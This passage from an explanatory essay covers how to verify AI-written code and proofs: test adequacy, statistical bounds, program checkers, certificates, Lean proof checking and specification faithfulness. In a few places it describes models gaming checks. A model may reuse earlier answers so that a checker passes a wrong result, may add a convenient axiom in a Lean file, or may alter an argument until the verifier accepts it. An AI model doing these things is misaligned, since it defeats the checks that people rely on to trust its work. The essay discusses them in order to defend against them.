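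For each fault, they drew tests at random from a model-written pool and kept only those that raised the score on the chosen criterion. They stopped when the kept tests scored as high as the whole pool, and repeated the process 100 times. The table gives the share of faults that the kept tests triggered, whether or not the tests' expected results were right. Figures are averaged over the five models.

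| Benchmark | Statement coverage | Branch coverage | Mutation score |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval+ | 15% | 18% | 17% |
| MBPP | 34% | 50% | 27% |
| BigCodeBench | 40% | 44% | 47% |
| NaturalCodeBench | 42% | 44% | 39% |
| Average | 33% | 39% | 32% |

No criterion was consistently best. The paper's abstract puts mutation testing slightly ahead, but branch coverage has the highest average here. When the researchers compared equal numbers of tests, the criteria did little better than picking tests at random.

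Tests that killed as many mutants as the whole pool still failed to trigger about two-thirds of the faults. The paper takes this as a sign that the coupling effect doesn't hold for the mistakes models make. That conclusion may be too strong, since the researchers chose faults for being hard to trigger. A 2017 study cited in the paper found that tests with higher mutation scores did detect more faults in programs written by human developers.

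Wrong expected results were an even bigger problem. The selected tests triggered about a third of the faults but detected only 1% to 2%. When models rewrote the assertions without seeing the code, detection rose by 6.6 percentage points on average for tests selected by mutation score, but didn't change for those selected by coverage. The paper attributes the lack of change to only the assertions being new, which is puzzling because better assertions should help any test that triggers a fault.

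In the July 2026 experiment by Konstantinou and colleagues, the tests that detected only about 14% of the faults ran 95% to 99% of the code's lines, depending on the model. A coding agent that reports 98% coverage has therefore given almost no information about whether the expected results in its tests are right.

### Random tests and the 3/n bound

Statistical testing requires no assumptions about what kinds of faults a program has. The tester draws *n* inputs at random, with the same frequencies as in actual use, and checks every result. If the program fails on a fraction *p* of inputs, it passes all *n* tests with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. This probability is 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, because *e*^−3 is about 0.05. So after *n* tests without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/*n*.

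For example, 200 passes give a 95% upper bound of 1.5% on the failure rate, and 3,000 passes give 0.1%. The 95% means that a program with a failure rate above the bound would have had less than a 5% chance of passing every test. The probability that this particular program is below the bound is not necessarily 95%, because it also depends on how reliable such programs usually are. Two hundred tests are a weak check, because a program that fails on 1.05% of inputs would pass all of them 12% of the time. The least reliable accepted program written by a coding agent had that failure rate.

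The bound also applies to faults of omission. Three random points in a square form an obtuse triangle about 73% of the time, so five triangles chosen this way would include at least one obtuse triangle more than 99% of the time. If their expected results were right, these five tests would almost certainly expose the faulty circle function, even if the tester hadn't thought of obtuse triangles.

The expected results still have to come from somewhere. If the oracle accepts a share *α* of the wrong results that occur, a random test fails with probability *p*(1 − *α*), and the bound becomes

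*p* ≤ 3 / (*n*(1 − *α*))

An oracle that accepts half of the wrong results doubles the bound on the failure rate. If it accepts all of them, as a copy of the faulty function would, passing tests provide no bound, however many there are.

### Inputs from real use

The test inputs also have to represent the inputs users will supply. Suppose a model invents 200 triangles that seem typical to it, and all of them are acute or right-angled. The faulty function passes every test, and the formula gives a bound of 1.5% on its failure rate. But if users supply triangles whose corners are random points in a square, the function fails about 73% of the time. The formula doesn't apply because the model chose the inputs instead of drawing them from real use.

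Recorded inputs from an existing system avoid this problem as long as the code is used in the same way. For example, a function that had worked for years on nearly equilateral triangles could fail constantly in a program that handles flat ones. For new software there may be no records, and any input distribution the model proposes also needs checking.

The tests also must not have influenced the program. If an agent revises its code until 200 known tests pass, it may have fixed only those 200 cases. To use the bound, someone has to draw 200 new inputs after the last revision, and another 200 if the agent changes the code again.

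### Why testing can't show very high reliability

The number of tests needed becomes impractical when failures must be extremely rare. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli (1991) considered systems such as aircraft controls, for which engineers may require a failure probability of one in a billion over a ten-hour mission. Such a system would fail about once in 10 billion hours, so testing one copy would take more than a million years, on average, to produce a failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, it would still take 114 years.

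One possible shortcut is to extrapolate from the faults that programmers have already fixed. Butler and Finelli tried this with data on a program whose failure rate fell from 98% of inputs to 0.08% over six versions. If the trend continued, which isn't guaranteed, programmers would have to remove about 17 faults to reach one failure in a billion hours, even if the program handled only one input a minute. Finding just the last of these faults would take about 22 billion tests, or 42 years of testing at a thousand times normal speed.

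Another shortcut is N-version programming, in which separate teams write versions of the same program. Testers could measure each version's failure rate and calculate how often two would fail together. But the calculation is valid only if the versions fail independently, and testers would have to observe joint failures to confirm that they do.

Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours. If failures were independent, two particular versions would fail together about once in 10 billion hours. If they actually fail together once in 10 million hours, a century of testing would probably reveal no joint failure. The testers might then conclude that the versions were independent and estimate a joint failure rate a thousand times too low. The same problem arises if the versions come from different language models.

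A developer who needs a failure rate below one in a thousand can test for it with 3,000 representative inputs and a trustworthy oracle. Life-critical software has far more extreme requirements, and Butler and Finelli conclude that its engineers must either accept a lower standard of reliability or give up trying to establish reliability by experiment.

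## Checkers and certificates for untrusted programs

Testing estimates a program's overall reliability, but often a user only needs to know whether a particular answer is right. In the late 1980s, Manuel Blum and Sampath Kannan showed that for some tasks a randomised procedure can check this with a proven error rate, partly by running the untrusted program on other inputs.

### The definition of a checker

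Kompella and Adleman (1991), in *Fast Checkers for Cryptography*, give Blum's definition. A program checker for a task is a randomised algorithm C. It receives an input x and a confidence setting k, and it can run an untrusted program P on any inputs it chooses. For every program P that always halts, every x and every k:

- If P is correct on all inputs, C outputs "correct" with probability at least 1 − 2^−k.
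- If P's answer on x is wrong, C outputs "buggy" with probability at least 1 − 2^−k.

If P is right on x but wrong on some other input, C may output either verdict. A verdict of "correct" therefore applies only to the answer on x, and a verdict of "buggy" may be due to a fault elsewhere in the program.

The false acceptance rate is at most 2^−k, which is less than one in a million for k = 20. This bound holds for each wrong answer separately, which is a much stronger guarantee than a low average. It holds even if the answer results from a mistake that every programmer makes, because the checker's uncertainty comes from its own random choices. By contrast, when a model reviews its own answer repeatedly, some errors pass nearly every review, so further reviews add little.

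### A checker for graph isomorphism

A graph is a set of points with lines joining some of them. Two graphs are isomorphic if relabelling the points of one turns it into the other. Blum and Kannan knew of no efficient algorithm that always decides whether two graphs are isomorphic, but they found an efficient checker for any program meant to do so.

Suppose P outputs that graphs G and H are isomorphic. The checker then uses P to find the relabelling. It marks a point of G, for example by attaching a distinctive cluster of extra points, marks a point of H in the same way, and runs P on the marked graphs. If P outputs that they are not isomorphic, the checker tries another point of H. When P outputs that they are isomorphic, the checker moves on to the next point of G. The checker ends up with either a complete relabelling, which it can verify line by line, or a contradiction among P's outputs.

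If P reports that G and H are not isomorphic, there is no relabelling to verify. The checker secretly flips a coin to choose G or H, relabels the chosen graph at random, and runs P on G and the relabelled graph. If P is correct, it reports a match exactly when the checker chose G.

If P was wrong and G and H are isomorphic, a randomly relabelled copy of G has the same distribution as a randomly relabelled copy of H, so P's output can't depend on the coin. It agrees with the coin half the time, and in all of k rounds with probability 2^−k.

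### Why a checker has to be fast

Every computable task has a trivial checker, which runs a correct program for the task and compares the answers. To exclude it, Blum and Kannan required a checker to be faster than any known program for the task. Formally, as inputs grow, the checker's running time, not counting its calls to the program being checked, must approach zero as a fraction of the time needed to solve the task.

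*A Guide to Self-Testing/Correcting Pairs* (Warmbrand, 2003) explains why a checker should run faster than any known solution to the task. A second program written to test the first is likely to contain the same mistake, a problem familiar from N-version programming. A checker that is faster than any known solution can't be solving the task again by a known method, so it must work differently.

Kompella and Adleman's checker is for modular exponentiation, the calculation behind RSA encryption, which finds the remainder when a power is divided by a number. For example, 2^10 divided by 11 leaves a remainder of 1. Suppose the program P returns 5 instead. The checker picks a random second exponent, say 3, and runs P on 2^3 and 2^13. P correctly returns 8 for both. Because 2^10 × 2^3 = 2^13, multiplying P's answers for 2^10 and 2^3 should also give a remainder of 8. But 5 × 8 leaves a remainder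 of 7, so the checker has found an error.

This is a metamorphic relation, but with a proven error bound. Before using the relation, the checker tests whether P is right for most exponents. If P passes, its other two answers are probably right, because the exponent is random. If both are right, they expose an error in the answer being checked.

The speed requirement guarantees that the checker uses a different method, but not that it does less work on inputs of ordinary size. For a 2,048-bit exponent, computing the power directly takes roughly 2,000 to 4,000 multiplications. With k = 20, one part of the checker's testing stage runs 2,420 rounds of several multiplications each. The checker does less work than direct computation only for much longer exponents.

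### Checking a matrix product

Freivalds' test is simpler and saves time on matrices of ordinary size. It checks a claimed product S of two matrices A and B, which are square grids of numbers. The checker picks a random column of numbers r, computes Br, multiplies the result by A, and compares it with Sr. If S is the true product, the two always match.

For example, let A have rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and let B have rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). Their product has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but a program returns a matrix S with 51 instead of 50. With r = (1, 1), Br is (11, 15) and A(Br) is (41, 93), while Sr is (41, 94), so the checker finds the error. With r = (1, 0), A(Br) and Sr are both (19, 43), so the checker misses the error.

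If the checker picks each entry of r as 0 or 1 with equal probability, a wrong product passes at most half the time. When the product is wrong, AB − S has at least one nonzero entry, d. With the other entries of r fixed, changing the entry that multiplies d from 0 to 1 changes the result for d's row by d, so at most one of the two choices can make that row match. Twenty independent rounds reduce the false acceptance rate below one in a million.

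Each round multiplies a matrix by a column three times. For matrices with 1,000 rows, that takes 3 million multiplications of single numbers, or 60 million for twenty rounds, compared with a billion to find the product by the schoolbook method. UC Davis' *Lecture 10* presents a version with random decimals between 0 and 1 for checking Strassen's method, which multiplies large matrices faster but is harder to program correctly.

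### Testing and correcting a program with itself

Manuel Blum, Michael Luby and Ronitt Rubinfeld went further by using a mostly correct program to compute right answers even on the inputs it gets wrong. Their method has two parts, which Warmbrand introduces with programs that find the remainder when a number x is divided by R.

A self-tester estimates how often the program is wrong on random inputs, without knowing any right answers. Its main component is the linearity test. It picks random numbers x₁ and x₂ and checks that

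P(x₁ + x₂) = P(x₁) + P(x₂),

where the addition on the right also keeps only the remainder. A program that always returns 0 passes this test, so the self-tester also checks that P(z + 1) = P(z) + 1 for random z, which that program fails. Metamorphic relations usually can't exclude a function that is consistently wrong. Here, Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld proved that a program that nearly always passes both tests must be right on most inputs.

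For multiplication with remainders, the self-tester passes any program that is wrong on at most 1/864 of random inputs (0.12%) and fails any program that is wrong on at least 1/16 (6.25%). Each guarantee holds with probability 1 − β, where the user chooses β. Programs with error rates in between may pass or fail. With β = 0.1%, the self-tester runs about 9,600 rounds of the linearity test and 270 rounds of the other test.

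The self-corrector then computes the answer for a particular input by splitting it into random parts. Suppose P always gives the wrong remainder when 37 × 52 is divided by 101. The corrector might split 37 into 80 + 58 and 52 into 15 + 37, since 80 + 58 = 138 leaves a remainder of 37. It runs P on the four products of the parts:

| Product | Remainder after division by 101 |
|---|---|
| 80 × 15 | 89 |
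| 80 × 37 | 31 |
| 58 × 15 | 62 |
| 58 × 37 | 25 |

The remainders add up to 207, which leaves 5, the correct answer. P never had to multiply 37 by 52.

Each of the four pairs is random on its own, so P gets each one wrong with probability at most 1/16 and gets all four right with probability at least 3/4. The corrector repeats this with new random splits and returns the most common result. After 12 ln(1/β) repetitions, or 83 for β = 0.1%, that result is right with probability at least 1 − β.

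Ordinary statistical testing is informative only if the test inputs resemble the ones users will supply. A self-corrector avoids this problem by converting each user's input into random inputs like those the self-tester used. This works only for functions whose value at any input can be computed from their values at random inputs, such as multiplication of integers, matrices or polynomials.

### Certificates

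A program can also make its answers easy to check by giving evidence for them. *Certifying Algorithms* (McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues, 2010) defines a certifying algorithm as one that outputs each answer with a certificate that the answer is right. A separate checker takes the input, the answer and the certificate, and accepts only if the certificate proves the answer correct. Blum and Kannan mainly checked programs in their standard form, whereas a certifying algorithm has to be written to produce the certificate.

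A sorting program, for example, must output a list that is in order and contains the same numbers as the original. The order is easy to check, but *Program Correctness through Self-Certification* notes that checking for the same numbers is essentially as hard as sorting, unless the program also outputs a certificate listing where each number came from. If it sorts (30, 10, 20) into (10, 20, 30), the certificate is (2, 3, 1), because the 10 was in position 2, the 20 in position 3 and the 30 in position 1. The checker confirms in one pass that each number matches the one at its listed position in the original and that no position appears twice.

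Suppose a faulty program returns (10, 10, 30). The list is in order and contains only numbers from the original. But both 10s would have to come from position 2, so no valid certificate exists and the checker rejects the answer.

The same checker works for every sorting program, however complicated, because the certificate depends only on what sorting means. A correct checker never accepts a wrong answer, but it may reject a correctly sorted list if the program gets the certificate wrong.

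### A certificate for the smallest circle

The circle example has a certificate too. The program returns a centre, a radius *r*, and a weight for each of the three points. The checker confirms that:

- every point is within *r* of the centre
- the weights are not negative and add up to 1
- every point with a positive weight is exactly *r* from the centre
- the weighted average of the points is the centre

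The last three conditions together require the centre to lie in the hull of the points on the circle. The hull of two points is the line segment between them, and the hull of three is the triangle they form.

These conditions prove that no smaller circle contains the points. Suppose the centre moves by a distance *t*. Because the old centre is the weighted average of the points on the circle, the weighted average of their squared distances from the new centre is *r*² + *t*². At least one point is therefore at least √(*r*² + *t*²) away, so a circle around the new centre needs a larger radius.

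For the points (0,0), (10,0) and (5,1), the right answer has centre (5,0) and radius 5. Its certificate gives the first two points a weight of ½ each and the third a weight of 0, and all the conditions hold. The faulty function returns the centre (5,−12) and radius 13. All three points are exactly 13 from that centre, but the centre lies outside the triangle they form. The only weights that add up to 1 and average the points to that centre are 6.5, 6.5 and −12. The checker rejects negative weights, so no certificate for this answer can pass.

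Whoever writes the checker needs to know what makes a circle the smallest, but not the correct radius or how the function works. A model that has confused the two circles might write a checker that only tests whether the three points lie on the circle, and that checker would accept 13.

### Which guarantees apply to language models

Blum's definition treats P as a fixed program whose output depends only on its current input. But a language model's answer in a chatbot session can depend on all the earlier questions and answers, as Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024) note in *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*. A model may also be able to tell that a question is a check.

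This can defeat the checker for modular exponentiation. Suppose a model has wrongly answered that 2^10 mod 11 is 5, and a script then prompts it for 2^3 and 2^13 mod 11 in the same conversation. The model may save work by multiplying its earlier answer by 2^3, which gives 7 for 2^13. The three answers then satisfy the relation, so the wrong answer of 5 passes. This can happen without deception, since reusing an earlier result is normal.

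Asking each question in a fresh context, without stating its purpose, prevents this. The model's answers still vary at random, but the argument for the self-corrector holds if the model is wrong on at most 1/16 of random questions, counting that variation. A greater difficulty is that few tasks have the necessary structure. For example, nobody knows how to work out the right summary of one document from summaries of random documents. The tasks that do have this structure are mostly arithmetic, which ordinary software already does more reliably than a language model.

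Other checks don't need a fixed program. Freivalds' test and certificate checkers examine finished output, so it doesn't matter how the model produced it. The graph checker also works against any strategy, because it verifies the relabelling directly in one case and relies on a hidden coin flip in the other. If the model runs the check itself and the coin flip appears in its context, its answers can match the coin every time, so a script has to make the random choices and keep them from the model.

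The theory also applies to code that a model has written, because once written, a function that keeps no memory between calls is an ordinary fixed program. A developer could ask the model for a circle function that also returns the weights, and run a trusted checker on every result. Unlike a set of tests, the checker would cover the inputs that users supply, including flat triangles that nobody thought to test.

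### Tasks with and without certificates

McConnell and colleagues know of more than 100 certifying algorithms, including ones for most of the problems in an introductory algorithms course. They also prove that almost any program can be made to certify its answers in a weak sense without becoming much slower, but the construction is artificial and requires a formal proof that the program is correct. For many problems, nobody has yet found a natural certificate.

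| Task | Certificate |
|---|---|
| Sort a list | The original position of each number |
| Colour a graph's points with two colours so that no line joins two of the same colour | The colouring or, if none exists, a closed loop with an odd number of lines |
| Find true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula | The values |
| Show that no values satisfy the formula | A formal proof, which may be very long |
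| Find the greatest common divisor of two numbers | Two whole-number multipliers |
| Find the smallest circle around three points | The centre and the weights |
| Write an essay or give personal advice | None known |

A certificate needs a specification precise enough for a simple procedure to test. Essays and advice as a whole have no such specification, although parts of them may. A script can confirm that a quotation appears in its source or that a budget adds up, but these checks don't show that the essay is persuasive or the advice wise.

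An input on which a program gives a wrong result, together with the right result, certifies that the program is faulty. Certifying that it is right on every input takes a proof, which is usually much harder to produce.

### Models trained to prove their answers

Amit and colleagues trained models to produce certificates as well as answers. They call a model self-proving if it usually gives a right answer with a proof that a fixed verifier accepts. The verifier is an ordinary algorithm that people have designed and proved sound. Soundness means that for any question and any wrong answer, the verifier accepts with probability at most *s*, whatever the model replies, even if the replies are chosen with full knowledge of how the verifier works and unlimited computing power. This guarantee no longer assumes that the program being checked is fixed.

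If a model convinces the verifier on a share β of questions, at least a share β − *s* of its answers must be right. More usefully, a sound verifier can reject a particular answer if it is wrong, whereas the model's average accuracy doesn't show whether that answer is right.

Their experiment used a very small model (6.3 million parameters) to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers up to 10,000. For 30 and 42, the answer is 6 and the certificate is the pair 3 and −2, because 3 × 30 − 2 × 42 = 6. Any number that divides both 30 and 42 must also divide 6, so no common divisor can be larger than 6. The verifier checks the sum and confirms that 6 divides both numbers. It never accepts a wrong answer, so *s* is zero.

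| Training | Right answers | Right answers with a valid proof | Share of right answers the verifier rejects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | – | – |
| Answers and proofs | 98.8% | 60.3% | 39% |
| The same, then rewards for accepted proofs | 98.9% | 78.3% | 21% |
| Answers and proofs with intermediate steps | 98.6% | 96.0% | 3% |

Learning to prove answers lowered accuracy by about one percentage point, and the main remaining problem was false rejection. The intermediate steps came from Euclid's algorithm, the standard method for this task. The models also proved more answers than the number of steps shown in training would allow, so they had learned to do more than copy those steps.

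The experiment is far from general use. Each task needs its own verifier and, with current training methods, its own model. The verifier only received a certificate, so the experiment didn't test a longer exchange of questions and answers. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024) points out that such methods rely on verifiers made by hand, and explores trained verifiers instead. A trained verifier might handle tasks that have no known certificate, but without a proof of soundness, its false acceptance rate has to be measured, as with any other model that reviews answers.

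### Answers that depend on human judgement

Some answers are right only if people judge them to be. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) study whether a verifier can check a long calculation that uses many human judgements while asking people for only a few of them. They cite a proof that this is impossible in general, because if the result depends on every judgement being right, the verifier has to check them all.

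Chen and colleagues show that a verifier can check a calculation without checking every judgement in it if the calculation is robust, meaning that its result stays the same when a small fraction ε of the judgements change. The model reports all the judgements, and the verifier checks a random sample. If more than a fraction ε are false, about 3/ε checks will find a false one 95% of the time. If no more than ε are false, they can't affect the result. The full protocols also require the model to prove that it combined the judgements correctly.

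One motivating example, a long legal contract in which every passage must be correct, is not robust in this sense. If one of a contract's 1,000 clauses is unacceptable, checking 300 clauses at random finds it only 30% of the time.

Chen and colleagues suggest that redundancy, such as asking several people and taking the majority answer, can make many tasks robust. This makes each judgement more reliable, but even if five people judge each clause of the contract, changing three of the 5,000 answers can still reverse the verdict. The method suits questions such as whether at least 90% of the clauses are acceptable, if the true share isn't close to 90%.

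### Errors in checkers

Checkers also have to be written by someone, and published ones have contained errors. The general version of the linearity test in Warmbrand's guide has an extra term that belongs only in the other test. For remainders, it would compare P(x₁ + x₂ + 1) with P(x₁) + P(x₂), so a correct program would fail every round. The guide's versions for particular functions don't have this mistake. Automatic graders have made similar errors. One in Ansari and colleagues' study rejected a correct formula because it was written differently.

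Both of these faults reject right answers, which people tend to notice. According to lecture slides from RWTH Aachen, the only harmful mistake is to accept a wrong result. The slides describe a sorting check that can tolerate some faults. It computes a number, called a hash, from each entry and compares the sum of the hashes for the original list with the sum for the sorted one. Even if the hash function has a bug, a correctly sorted list gives the same total as long as equal entries get equal hashes. But a bug can make the check accept wrong answers. If the hash of each entry were the entry itself, (15, 15, 30) would pass as a sorted version of (30, 10, 20), because both add up to 60.

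Checkers are usually much simpler than the programs they check, so proving a checker correct is more practical than proving the program correct. *Program Correctness through Self-Certification* presents a 14-line sorting checker and verifies it with a proof assistant. It contrasts this with a 1,000-line compiler optimisation whose proof took 10,000 lines and more than a year of an expert's work. Proving a checker correct shows that it tests the conditions its author wrote down, but those conditions can still be wrong.

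## When the specification is wrong

Software engineers distinguish verification, which shows that an output meets its specification, from validation, which shows that the specification describes what the user wanted. *claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026) traces the distinction to Barry Boehm, who in 1984 contrasted building the product right with building the right product. In the paper's example, a user asks for a program that sorts a list, but the specification only requires the output to be in increasing order. A program that ignores its input and returns an empty list meets this specification, because an empty list has nothing out of order. A proof of this would be correct but useless to the user.

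### How a proof assistant checks a proof

Proof assistants such as Lean check definitions, theorems and proofs written in a formal language. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* explains that proofs for human readers skip obvious steps, but Lean needs every one. People writing Lean proofs therefore rely on tactics, which are programs that search for pieces of a proof and fill in the details. Lean's kernel, a small program at its core, checks that each step of the resulting complete derivation follows from axioms, definitions and earlier theorems.

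According to *Type Checking in Lean 4*, nobody needs to trust Lean's tactics, because they have to produce a derivation that the kernel can check. A Lean proof is a kind of certificate, so it doesn't matter whether an expert, a language model or a random search produced it.

A model can still cheat or cut corners in the rest of the file, for example by adding a convenient axiom. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* groups unreviewed AI-generated proofs with malicious ones and recommends a stricter procedure for them. A trusted person writes a file containing the theorem's statement without a proof. A tool called comparator then checks that the model's theorem matches this statement exactly, including every definition it depends on. It also checks that the proof uses only permitted axioms and that several separately written kernels accept it.

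Kernels can have bugs too. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) describes one that let a malicious program get a proof of any theorem accepted, even a false one. A separately written kernel, nanoda, didn't have this bug. But Ramana Kumar, who discovered the bug, showed that a single proof could exploit both it and an unrelated one in nanoda. Developers have fixed both bugs. Using several kernels protects well against accidents, but less well against someone who looks for a bug in each.

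Even with perfect kernels, the trusted file may contain the wrong statement. Lean can check that someone has proved a statement, but not that it is the one they intended to prove.

### True theorems about the wrong circle

A model that misreads "the smallest circle containing the points" as "the circle through the points" can turn that misreading into a formal statement and prove that its function satisfies it. The table shows three possible statements about the circle the function returns for three points that don't lie on a line.

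| Statement | Radii allowed for (0,0), (10,0), (5,1) | True of the faulty function? |
|---|---|---|
| The circle contains all three points | 5 or more | Yes |
| The circle passes through all three points | 13 | Yes |
| The circle contains all three points, and no smaller circle does | 5 | No |

The kernel would accept a valid proof of either of the first two statements. A proof of the second would even rule out errors in the formula, since it shows that the function finds the circle through the points for every triangle. The shared blind spot is now in the statement rather than the proof, and the kernel can't detect it there. If the model had written the third statement, its attempt to prove it would have failed, which might have revealed the mistake.

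Silva, Amaral and colleagues (2026), in *DafnyCert*, define several ways for a specification to allow too much or too little. A specification is:

- strong if it allows exactly one output for every permitted input
- weak if it allows more than one output for some permitted input
- infeasible if it allows no output for some permitted input
- vacuous if it permits no inputs at all.

For example, a specification that covers only triangles with two angles over 90° is vacuous. No such triangle exists, so every function satisfies it.

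The first statement in the table is weak and the other two are strong, so strength doesn't distinguish the second from the third. Silva and colleagues acknowledge that a strong specification may describe the wrong behaviour. A weak specification can also be correct. If a user asks for any route shorter than 10 km, the specification should allow every such route.

### Theorems that many people can read

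The statement of a famous theorem is usually much easier to check than its proof. In September 2026, Anthropic published an AI-generated Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Its final statement is that if *n* is at least 3 and *a*, *b* and *c* are positive whole numbers, then *a*^*n* + *b*^*n* ≠ *c*^*n*. Asher (2026), in *What did the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem formalize?*, notes that this is also the statement in Mathlib, a shared Lean library, so readers don't have to rely on the model's interpretation of the theorem.

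A mistake in such a short statement would be easy to spot. Without the word "positive", it would be false, because 0³ + 1³ = 1³, so no proof could exist. If it covered only exponents divisible by 4, it would be true but far easier to prove, and a reader would notice the restriction.

Asher found that some intermediate results in the code differ from those in the papers it draws on. For instance, some cover only the curves that the proof needs. This doesn't weaken the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, but a reader can't assume that the code confirms the more general results in the papers.

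The original proof of the classification of finite simple groups, the building blocks of finite groups, fills about 15,000 pages by about 100 mathematicians. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how its staff directed dozens of AI agents for 24 days to produce a complete Lean proof of about 43.1 million lines. Nobody has to read all those lines to trust the result. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues state the theorem in one sentence in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*. It sorts the finite simple groups into three broad kinds (cyclic groups of prime order, alternating groups and groups of Lie type), plus 26 exceptions called sporadic groups. Readers need to check both that sentence and the definitions of those groups, which are much longer.

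The project exposed an error in a published argument for the Unbalanced Group Theorem, a key step in the classification. Cook (2026) points out in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* that the theorem is true. The Lean proof establishes it with a different argument. A kernel is best at catching this kind of error, a wrong argument for a true statement.

A Lean proof doesn't necessarily confirm the written proof that accompanies it. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) compares the Lean and written versions of OpenAI's proof that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow can blow up, and finds that the two versions do not correspond. A model that translates a flawed argument into Lean may change the argument until Lean accepts it, so the theorem can be true while the written argument remains wrong. The paper also proves that no algorithm can resolve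 every ambiguity in mathematical prose.

Outside readers can find faults in a formal statement quickly. In January 2026, members of the Lean community examined another claimed formalisation about the Navier–Stokes equations. They pointed out that its definition of a solution set no condition on the domain, so an empty domain would satisfy it (Zulip Chat Archive, 2026).

However, few statements get this much attention. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) discusses 722 mathematics papers that OpenAI released in October, about 45% of them with some Lean code. It says that readers need to run certain tests before relying on AI-generated Lean code, and that nobody had yet run them systematically for these papers. OpenAI has retracted three of the papers that had no Lean code because of a sign error, which a kernel would catch.

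### Specifications for ordinary software

A specification for ordinary software can be long and new, and the model that writes the program often writes the specification too. The specification may also leave out whole parts of the program's behaviour. A post on kirancodes.me describes bugs found by testing lean-zip, a partly verified program for handling compressed files. The proofs did not cover how its archive parser handled a size given in the file. The parser used the size without checking it, so a malicious file could make the program unusable.

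*Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026) measured how faithfully models turn ordinary language into formal specifications. It asked six models to write specifications in Verus, a tool for verifying Rust programs, for 581 programming-contest problems. Each specification had to define the valid inputs and the correct outputs, and it counted as faithful only if it gave the right verdict on every test.

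Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote faithful specifications for 77.8% of the problems, GPT-5.3 Codex for 57.8% and Claude Opus 4.6 for 51.1%. The three open-weight models did so for 21.5–25.5%, partly because many of their specifications did not compile. Agarwal and colleagues also found that GPT-5.3 Codex wrote a correct Python program for 153 (82%) of 187 problems on which its specification was wrong, so many of the failures weren't due to an inability to solve the problem.

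Those models wrote specifications without seeing a finished program. In *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave three models both a requirement and a C program that might be wrong. A faithful specification should make verification fail on a wrong program. The models wrote a faithful specification for only about a quarter of the 903 wrong programs.

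Wrong programs passed verification in 185 of 2,709 attempts (6.8%). In 111 of these cases, the specification matched the program's wrong behaviour, and in the other 74 it was too weak to expose the fault. Correct programs passed in only 18.5% of attempts, often because the tools could not complete a proof. A pass therefore multiplied the odds that a program was correct by about 2.7, which would raise a 50% chance to about 73%. Wang and colleagues turned off the models' extended reasoning, so these figures may understate what the models can do.

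They also tried having the models work out the expected behaviour from the requirement before seeing the code. The number of wrong programs that received a faithful specification barely changed, rising from 676 of 2,709 attempts to 680. With several rounds of feedback from the verifier and a model acting as judge, the number rose to 799. Expected results written without seeing the code can avoid repeating the code's mistakes, but here the models still saw the code before they finished the specification.

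### Specifications that require too little

Silva and colleagues examined 3,910 pieces of code in Dafny, a language in which programmers write specifications alongside the code and a tool tries to prove that the code meets them. All the code had passed verification, but 3,323 of the specifications (85%) were weak. One of the two benchmarks had asked a model for a deliberately weak specification of each problem as well as a strong one, so the 85% isn't an error rate. But in that benchmark's files with a single piece of code, 70% of the specifications labelled strong were also weak.

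One of these specifications was for a program that counts how many rungs to add to a ladder so that no step is too long. The specification required only that the answer not be negative. With a single rung at height 463 and a maximum step of 1, the original program returned 462. A program that always returned 0 also passed verification.

A program can pass verification with almost no specification. In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) used Claude Opus 4.7 to reproduce an earlier method for writing verified programs. Dafny accepted 99.1% of the programs on HumanEval, but 94.7% of the accepted programs had no postcondition, the part of a specification that describes the output. The proofs still covered properties such as termination. A high verification rate can therefore be weak evidence that programs are correct. The result doesn't show that the model was unable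 to write postconditions, because the prompt's example had none either.

Vempaty and colleagues' method requires every program to have a postcondition that refers to a separate specification, but 11.5% of its verified programs failed hidden tests on one benchmark and 14.8% failed on another. A wrong specification is one likely cause, though faulty tests or translation tools can also make a verified program fail.

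Models seem to rarely write trivial specifications when the task calls for real ones. *Re:Form* (2025) classified 115 failures by models trained to write Dafny specifications. Sixty were too weak, 51 could not be verified, and four were trivial. Weak specifications are also harder to notice than trivial ones. In *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025), a specification for convolution, a way of combining two lists of numbers, fixes only the length of the result, so a list of zeros of the right length would satisfy it.

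### Testing a specification

One safeguard is to test a specification on known inputs and outputs before proving anything about a program. Agarwal and colleagues used four kinds of test:

- valid inputs, which the specification should accept
- invalid inputs, which it should reject
- right outputs, which it should accept
- wrong outputs, which it should reject.

Many of these tests came from contestants' attempts to break each other's programs. When an attempt succeeded, the targeted program's output on that test was known to be wrong.

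A specification needs to be tested on cases it should reject, because one that accepts everything passes all the other tests. When Agarwal and colleagues used only valid inputs and correct outputs, GPT-5.3 Codex appeared to succeed on 76.6% of the problems. Adding invalid inputs and wrong outputs lowered this to 57.8%. The tests also caught errors that the model missed when it reviewed its own specifications. It approved 49 of 191 wrong ones (26%).

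For the flat triangle (0,0), (10,0) and (5,1), a specification of the smallest enclosing circle should accept a radius of 5 and reject a radius of 13. Both wrong statements about the circle fail this test because they accept 13. But if the model supplies the expected answers, it may mark 13 as right and 5 as wrong.

Some tests of a specification don't require known answers. Silva and colleagues look for weak specifications by making mutants of a verified program. If a mutant still passes verification but gives a different output on some valid input, the specification is weak. To prove that a specification is strong, they use Dafny to show from the specification alone that any two allowed outputs for the same input must be equal.

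These methods can't detect a specification that precisely describes the wrong task, such as one that always requires the circle through all three points. Results in *AxDafny* (2026) suggest that this happens in practice. Models had helped write its 250 specifications, and people had reviewed them. None accepted a placeholder program, but when a model compared them with the original problems, it flagged 14 as mismatches.

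### Translating it back into words

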